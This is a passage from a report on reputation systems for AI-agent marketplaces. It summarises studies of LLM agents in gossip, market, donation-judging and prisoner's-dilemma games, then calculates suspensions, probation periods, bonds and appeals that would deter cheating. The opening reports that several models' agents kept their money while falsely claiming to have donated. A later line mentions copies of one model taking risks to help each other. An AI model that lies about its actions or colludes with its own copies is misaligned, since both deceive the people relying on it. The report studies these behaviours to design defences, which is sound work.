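Kimi, Qwen and Llama often kept their money and claimed to have donated. In one case, Qwen reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so other agents wouldn't know whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still works for most models when donors can lie. But a marketplace open to every model would also have to deal with the three for which it mostly failed. It could publish a seller's account of a deal only if there was evidence for it.

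The problem with unexplained ratings is easier to fix. Without an explanation of the numbers, o4-mini had no reason to expect a reward for donating. Adding one sentence to explain them raised its donation rate from 20% to 99%.

### Whether buyers reward a good record

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller can supply high quality, which costs her 1, or low quality, which costs nothing. A buyer can order a customised product for 3 or a standard one for 1, or buy nothing. The resulting gains are:

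| | Customised order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Low quality | Seller 3, buyer 0 | Seller 1, buyer 1 |

In a single deal, the seller always earns 1 more by supplying low quality. A buyer who expects this orders the standard product, and buyer and seller each gain only 1. Public reviews could give sellers a reason to supply high quality and buyers a reason to order customised products. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

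| Model | High quality, no reviews | High quality, reviews | Customised orders, no reviews | Customised orders, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 11% | 99% | 8% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 27% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 | 26% | 99% | 15% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 80% | 1% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

With Kimi, reviews led almost all sellers to supply high quality, but most buyers still didn't order the customised product. Buyers hardly rewarded the sellers' good reputation, and the sellers' average gain fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round. GPT-4o mini had donated almost every time in the gossip game, yet reviews had little effect on it in this game, so a model's generosity in one game is a poor guide to how it will trade.

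Every review in this market came from a buyer who had just dealt with the seller. Real registries don't guarantee this, so the results provide little evidence about whether buying agents can resist paid positive reviews.

### Remembering earlier partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that carried memories from one encounter to the next. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini in the main tests. Some had instructions to care about the group, and others to care about themselves. After each encounter, an agent assessed its partner in writing, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about the partner to others.

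The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could exploit. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end of each game, depending on which parts of the system were switched on.

| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
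| Assessments only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents cooperated far more when they had to judge each partner and could use that judgment to choose whom to meet again. Memory alone was not enough, since agents without assessments also had a memory of past events. Gossip added little, probably because agents could learn about partners directly. In Zhu and colleagues' games, no pair met twice, so gossip was the only way to learn about a stranger.

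The gossip was also a poor warning system, since about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was positive. Complaints are similarly scarce on eBay.

These results depend heavily on the set-up. Without any reputation system, GPT-4o mini cooperated 9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma run by Ren and colleagues and 91% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' version. The payoffs and prompts differed, but both games gave agents a similar reason to defect. A designer who ran only one of these tests could badly misjudge how much the model needs a penalty to make it cooperate.

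### Replacing agents and retraining them

A principal can replace an agent that earns too little. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test of how such replacement affects a population. Twelve agents each started with 10 units and took turns giving some of their money to strangers, who received twice the amount. A donor could see what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and one step further back. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed, and six new ones read their strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

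Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous and richer on average, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents did not. But this happened in only three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their money in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

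Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend money to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's money. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and did better on average than before. Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

The replacement rule in this experiment favors wealthy agents, whether or not they got rich by cooperating. Likewise, a shop that keeps its most profitable agent will keep one that cheats unless customers refuse to deal with that agent. The principal's choice of which agent to keep therefore strengthens an existing ban but can't replace one. Each group also contained only one kind of model, while a real market would mix them.

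Training could change the model itself, but the developer has to connect each act to its effect on reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. An agent that refuses to help saves money immediately but loses later, when other agents read a bad report about it and help it less. By then it has dealt with many others, and ordinary training methods have difficulty identifying which act caused the loss.

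Their own method has three steps:

1. The learning agent watches the others and builds a model of how they rate and treat each other.
2. It uses this model to calculate how a slightly larger or smaller donation would change its ratings, and how those ratings would change what it later receives.
3. It adjusts its behaviour in the direction that raises its total payoff.

This agent reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Four other training methods produced agents that treated every partner alike, even when the best policy was to help some and refuse others. The learners were small purpose-built programs, not language models, and the population around them was fixed. The experiment shows a problem that developers may face, but it doesn't show how well today's training methods for language models handle it.

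### Whether refusing a cheat looks bad

A ban works only if trusters refuse the betrayer, but an observer might mistake this refusal for bad behaviour. In research on indirect reciprocity, where people help those who have helped others, a norm is a rule for judging a donor's act. Under all four norms in the table, helping a person in good standing is good and refusing to help them is bad. The norms differ in how they judge a donor's act when the recipient is in bad standing.

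| Norm | Donor who helps a bad recipient | Donor who refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation with shared ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from Pires, Samson and colleagues' *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025). They simulated 100 people who copied whichever behaviour was most successful. Help was worth five times what the helper gave up, and errors happened occasionally. To learn which norms language models follow, they gave 21 models 43,200 descriptions of people helping or refusing each other and asked whether the donor was good or bad. The study examines models as judges, so it doesn't test whether a penalty changes an agent's conduct.

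Nearly all the models agreed about recipients in good standing. For recipients in bad standing, most fell between image score and simple standing, and newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was near stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image score with shunning, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule.

Stern judging works best when everyone shares the same ratings, but very badly when they don't. Suppose Dan refuses to help Bob. An observer who thinks Bob is bad will approve, and one who thinks Bob is good will disapprove. They now disagree about Dan too, and will disagree about whoever deals with him next. Under image score, both would mark Dan down for refusing. In the simulation with private opinions, Llama 3.3's norm led to almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which was close to image score, still led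 to a moderate amount.

A marketplace that uses a model to rate traders should therefore tell it whether refusing a banned trader counts as misconduct. Vague moral instructions are risky because their effect can differ between models. When Pires and colleagues asked models to imagine themselves in the donor's place, Phi-4 moved towards simple standing but Llama 3.1 8B moved towards shunning. Telling models that the goal was to maximise cooperation moved all the models tested towards image score, under which people are rated badly for joining a ban.

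The ratings also varied with details that should not matter. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background the names suggested, and the story's setting had a larger effect.

### Forgiveness between repeated partners

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each partner was either another agent or one of ten simple programs, including tit for tat. Each agent could read the history of the current match and knew the chance (10%, 25% or 75%) that the match would end after each round. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. This setup tests how agents reason about a partner's future behaviour without any public record.

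With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the game has at most a 50% chance of ending after each round. It can therefore work at the two lower chances, but not at 75%.

The models differed in how they treated a partner who defected. Google's Gemini models retaliated, and also exploited partners who kept cooperating. OpenAI's models cooperated more, and did badly against hostile opponents as a result. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's agent and all but one of its other rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, and often went back to cooperating after a partner had exploited it or after it had successfully defected itself. It still did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini when they competed.

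Language-model agents have been much less forgiving in other experiments. Ren and colleagues cite work by Akata and co-authors in which agents often defected permanently after a single betrayal.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and Claude took part in just one. No moves were accidentally reversed in the tournaments, although one of the programs chose its moves at random. The results therefore show how models respond to real defections, but not whether two agents could resume cooperating after one mistakes a lost parcel for theft.

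### How old the evidence is

| Experiment | Language models | Years of release |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip game and market | The eight models and modes in the first table of results | 2024–2025 |
| Assessments of earlier partners | GPT-4o mini in the main tests | 2024 |
| Replacement over generations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Judging donors | 21 models, including Llama 2, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 | 2023–2025 |
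| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 2023–2025 |

None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. The best-supported finding is that agents cooperate more when they can learn about each other's past conduct, since two teams found it using different games and prompts. The evidence that different companies' models differ in forgiveness is much weaker. Even successive models from one company can judge the same conduct differently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Pires and colleagues' tests. Claude 3 Haiku's forgiving play is therefore weak evidence of how a Claude model from 2026 would behave.

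A marketplace can instead test the models its traders use now. It could offer each model the same tempting deal with a public review, without one, and then after announcing that the deal is the last. The test should also include copies of one model that can talk to each other, since some copies in the Hugging Face incident took risks to help one another.

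## A trust rule for an agent marketplace, worked through

Suppose each software agent in a marketplace does one job per period. A customer pays $100 for a job, and the agent makes a $10 profit if it does the work. It can make $100 more than that by cheating. It has a 98% chance of still trading next period, and a new identity costs it $5. Its principal has told it to earn as much as possible over its whole career, so later losses affect what it does now.

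### From a lifetime ban to a suspension

A lifetime ban costs the agent all its future profit:

10 × 0.98/(1 − 0.98) = $490

This is far more than the $100 it gains by cheating, so the ban deters it. But if the agent can return under a new identity and immediately get full-size jobs, cheating costs it only 0.98 × 5 = $4.90.

If the agent can't change identities, the marketplace can use a milder penalty. A suspension of T periods costs the agent

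10 × (s + s² + … + s^T) = 490 × (1 − s^T)

Eleven periods cost $97.64, which is slightly too little. Twelve cost $105.49, so a 12-period suspension deters cheating if the marketplace catches every betrayal.

If the marketplace catches only half of betrayals, a suspension must cost the agent at least $200 to make the average penalty $100. A suspension of 25 periods costs $194.30 and one of 26 costs $200.22, so the marketplace needs 26. If it catches fewer than about 20% of betrayals, even a lifetime ban is too weak, because the ban costs the agent $490 and 20% of that is only $98.

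### Making a new identity cost as much as the suspension

The marketplace can make new identities less attractive by putting newcomers on probation. Suppose their first n jobs are a tenth of the usual size and pay $1 instead of $10. An agent that starts again then loses $9 on each of these jobs, as well as the $5 for the identity:

0.98 × 5 + 9 × (s + s² + … + s^n) = 4.90 + 441 × (1 − s^n)

With 12 probation jobs, starting again costs $99.84, so an agent still gains 16 cents by cheating. With 13, starting again costs $106.76, slightly more than the $105.49 cost of the 12-period suspension, so a caught agent does better to serve the suspension.

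If only half of cheating is detected, 13 jobs are not enough. A cheat would start again for $107 rather than accept the $200 suspension, so its average penalty would be only about $53. It takes 29 jobs to make a new identity cost more than the suspension ($200.43, compared with $195.42 for 28 jobs).

| Betrayals caught | Shortest suspension | Cost of the suspension | Probation jobs needed | Cost of starting again |
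|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 periods | $105 | 13 | $107 |
| 80% | 15 periods | $128 | 17 | $133 |
| 50% | 26 periods | $200.22 | 29 | $200.43 |
| 25% | 84 periods | $400 | 113 | $401 |

The marketplace has to change the suspension and the probation together. If it raised the suspension to 40 periods but kept 29 probation jobs, cheats would start again for about $200, so the extra 14 periods would deter nobody. Some of the margins in the table are only cents, so a real marketplace should add a few periods to the suspension and a few jobs to the probation.

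The 29-job probation that deters betrayal also costs honest newcomers about $200 of the $500 profit they could expect without it. Better detection would reduce this loss, because a marketplace that caught 80% of betrayals instead of 50% could cut probation from 29 jobs to 17.

The marketplace could also hold back part of the payment. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 that locks a customer's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. Suppose the marketplace holds $60 of each payment this way, and an agent loses that money if the evaluator catches it cheating. If the evaluator catches cheating half the time, a 17-period suspension and 19 probation jobs would then be enough.

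### Stealing from small jobs

Probation creates a new problem. Suppose an agent can gain $10 more by cheating on a small job, and the marketplace catches half of this cheating. An honest newcomer pays $5 for its identity, earns about $22 on probation and can expect another $278 from full-size jobs, for a net gain of about $295.

A thief can instead steal on every small job and buy a new identity whenever the marketplace catches it. The thief takes $11 per job, or $550 over an average career of 50 jobs. Its first identity costs $5 and the later ones cost about $122.50 in total, which leaves $422.50. Repeated theft therefore earns $127 more than honest entry.

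A bond can remove this gain. A thief that the marketplace catches would lose the bond, B, and have to buy a new identity. Theft stops paying when

10 = 0.5 × (B + 4.90)

so the bond must be about $15. The repeated thief's career earnings then fall to about $47. Honest agents get the bond back when they finish probation.

A bond of about $10 would be enough to deter an agent that wants to finish probation, because it would also lose its progress if caught. The higher figure is for agents that plan to keep stealing. An agent doing its last job before leaving the market doesn't need a new identity, so deterring it would take a $20 bond.

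### Spare accounts

So far, the agent has used one account at a time. During a 26-period suspension, it could open a second account, do 26 small jobs there and then return to the first. This would reduce its loss from being caught from $200 to $185. If half of all cheating is detected, the average loss is $92.55, so cheating is profitable again.

Suppose a principal can find only one full-size job per period but also has time for small jobs. It can use the small jobs to take a spare account through probation before cheating on its main account, so a suspension costs it almost nothing.

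The marketplace therefore has to suspend all of a principal's accounts together, which requires a fuller identity than a name or wallet address. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity also cover its operator, its model or software version, its wallet permissions, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour.

Recording the version helps because an agent with a new model may behave differently. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, recommend treating major updates as probation. But if every update meant another 29 small jobs, each one would cost an honest principal about $200, as much as a suspension for cheating. Principals would then have a reason to delay updates, including ones that make their agents safer. Three small jobs would cost only about $26 and could still reveal an obvious fault.

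### Adding false marks and appeals

Now suppose that 2% of honest full-size jobs lead to a false mark, and each mark brings a suspension. With q and r again as the false-mark and missed-betrayal rates, an honest agent that has finished probation can expect to earn

G = 10/[1 − s + sq(1 − s^T)]

The suspension deters the agent if

100 ≤ s(1 − q − r)(1 − s^T) × G

With a 50% detection rate, a 2% false-mark rate raises the shortest effective suspension from 26 periods to 65. If the false-mark rate reached 2.7%, even a lifetime ban would be ineffective.

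The marketplace can let marked agents appeal. Suppose again that wrongly marked agents who appeal win 90% of the time, and that every cheat appeals and 10% of them win.

| | False-mark rate | Betrayals punished | Shortest suspension | Honest earnings after probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false marks | 0% | 50% | 26 periods | $500 |
| False marks, no appeals | 2% | 50% | 65 periods | $291 |
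| 90% of wrongly marked agents appeal | 0.38% | 45% | 35 periods | $457 |
| 20% of wrongly marked agents appeal | 1.64% | 45% | 71 periods | $310 |

Allowing appeals shortens the required suspension by almost half if honest agents use them. If few honest agents do, the suspension has to be longer than it would be without appeals.

With the 35-period suspension, probation must rise to 41 jobs to keep cheats from starting over. The probation bond also rises to about $17 because some thieves now win their appeals. Even if small jobs never lead to false marks, an honest newcomer can expect to earn only about $223 after paying for its identity.

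A larger bond would be better for newcomers who can afford it. If an agent risked $224 on every full-size job, the bond would deter cheating without suspension or probation. False marks would cost an honest agent about 85 cents per job, and it could expect to earn about $452 over its career, minus whatever the locked money could have earned elsewhere. The marketplace could let newcomers choose between the bond and probation, but only if it can link accounts that belong to the same principal. Otherwise, cheats with spare accounts will choose probation.

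### Adding a deletion date

A mark that customers can still see after the suspension prolongs the penalty, which gives an agent that cheated more reason to start again under a new identity. The marketplace should therefore hide the mark from customers once the agent returns.

The marketplace can still use the mark privately to find habitual cheats. A person could review any agent that gets a second mark within ten jobs of its return, and the marketplace could delete the first mark after those ten jobs. At the 45% rate of punishment, this would flag 99.7% of agents that cheated on all ten jobs, but only 3.7% of honest agents. If the marketplace kept the mark for 100 jobs, 32% of honest agents would face a review, and hardly any more habitual cheats would be found.

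Early deletion doesn't make occasional cheating profitable, because each betrayal still risks another 35-period suspension. The review catches agents whose principals ignore that risk or whose software is faulty.

### What to monitor

The marketplace can't observe its missed-betrayal rate directly, and the numbers it started with will change. It should look for signs that the rule is failing:

- **Bursts of new identities.** If new accounts appear soon after a round of suspensions, cheats may be starting again, and probation may be too short. Looking only for accounts created together would miss many of them. Xiong and colleagues found that batch transactions created 48% of the agents registered on Ethereum under ERC-8004, but only 22 of the 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain. A burst can also be innocent, for example when a platform registers agents for its users.
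- **Scores bunched at the top.** With a 2% false-mark rate, 10,000 honest jobs should produce about 200 marks before appeals. If there are only 20, customers may have stopped reporting problems, or agents may be buying praise. The marketplace can check by auditing random jobs. If the audits show that it catches 30% of betrayals instead of 50%, the suspension in the version without false marks must rise from 26 periods to 57.
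- **Cheating just after recovery.** Betrayals may cluster just after agents finish probation or a suspension. This could mean that some principals treat the penalty as a business expense, because they gain more than $100 by cheating or face less than a 50% chance of being caught.
- **Honest agents leaving.** False marks or a long probation may be driving them out. Their departure also weakens the threat to those who stay if it means less future business. If the survival probability fell from 0.98 to 0.95, a lifetime ban would cost only $190, and at half detection it would no longer deter a $100 theft.

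The number of registered agents is a poor measure of success. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

### How published designs differ

The marketplace in this example has only one kind of job. For marketplaces with several, *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each kind, which also shows how strictly the work was checked. In the paper's example, a customer needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate but has done only ten security jobs, all checked by automated scanners. The system favours another agent, which has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all checked by experts.

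Keeping a separate record for each kind of work would stop an agent from using easy jobs to qualify for unfamiliar ones. But if a marketplace had five kinds of work and required 29 small jobs for each, an agent would need to complete 145 jobs to qualify for all of them. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could post larger stakes, start with isolated test tasks or complete demonstrations. They leave the best mix to future research, and their proposal includes no experiment.

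Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, rely more on the people behind the agents. Every agent has a human owner on record, and any agent it creates inherits that owner, which would help with the problem of spare accounts. Owners put up a stake, and a panel of at least five people can freeze agents or order penalties. The stake deters an agent if

chance of detection × stake × share forfeited > gain from cheating

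If half of thefts are detected, deterring a $100 theft requires a stake of more than $200 when a caught agent forfeits the whole stake, or more than $400 when it forfeits half. Like Gatta and colleagues' threshold, this condition leaves out the future business the agent would lose.

Agents in AgentCity start with a reputation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those with lower scores can be paid up to 25% less than normal, and those with higher scores up to 25% more. An agent whose score has fallen below 0.5 would gain by re-registering as a new agent, so the design depends on accurate ownership records. When Ruan and Zhang published the design, they had completed only small pilot studies and had no results from their main experiment.

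Hu and Rong compare six ways to establish trust between agents and conclude that none is enough alone. Two of these are an agent's own claims and credentials from others, and the table lists the other four.

| Method | Use in the example marketplace | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Marks and suspensions | An agent can behave well until the stakes are high, then cheat |
| Stake | The probation bond | It needs reliable findings of fault and favours richer agents |
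| Proof | None, though signed records of work could improve detection | It can be expensive, and an agent can prove that it followed a harmful instruction correctly |
| Constraint | Small jobs for newcomers | It also limits useful work, and an agent may escape its restrictions |

They would vary the mix with the risk. Small, reversible payments might need only a modest bond and an adequate reputation. For high-stakes tasks, they would require proof for every transaction and a stake based on the worst possible loss. A good reputation could help an agent win such a task but not replace the proof. They argue for this design by comparing existing systems and did not test it in a market.

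### Tasks that need limits in advance

When half of thefts are detected, a lifetime ban from this marketplace can deter thefts worth up to $245. If an agent could steal $50,000 from a customer's bank account, a bond would have to be $100,000 to deter it on its own. A $100 limit on each transfer would not be enough either, because the agent could make 500 transfers. The bank would also need to limit the daily total.

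Penalties also do little to prevent mistakes. If an agent wrongly deletes a hospital's patient records, blacklisting it won't restore them. Hu and Rong likewise point out that stakes can't prevent a single catastrophic action if the penalty comes only afterwards.

A task needs limits set in advance when one failure could cause harm that nobody can undo or that the principal could not pay for. Examples include changing a patient's medication, controlling a power grid, deleting the only copy of important data and publishing private information. Tomašev and colleagues also count financial trades and emails to outsiders as irreversible, but the harm from these is often small enough that a simple cap or a quick approval is sufficient.

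The limits should match the action. An agent that answers questions about medical records can have permission to read certain rows but not to change them. For payments, Hu and Rong describe the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard from Google, PayPal and others in which the customer signs a mandate that can include a spending cap. The mandate proves what the customer authorised, but not that the agent chose the right product.

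For tasks that could endanger lives, Hu and Rong recommend several layers of protection, including human approval, more than one agent or signature, and limits that nobody can override. Tomašev and colleagues add that when an irreversible and critical task starts to go wrong, the system should stop it or call a person at once. If the task is reversible, the system can give it to another agent instead.
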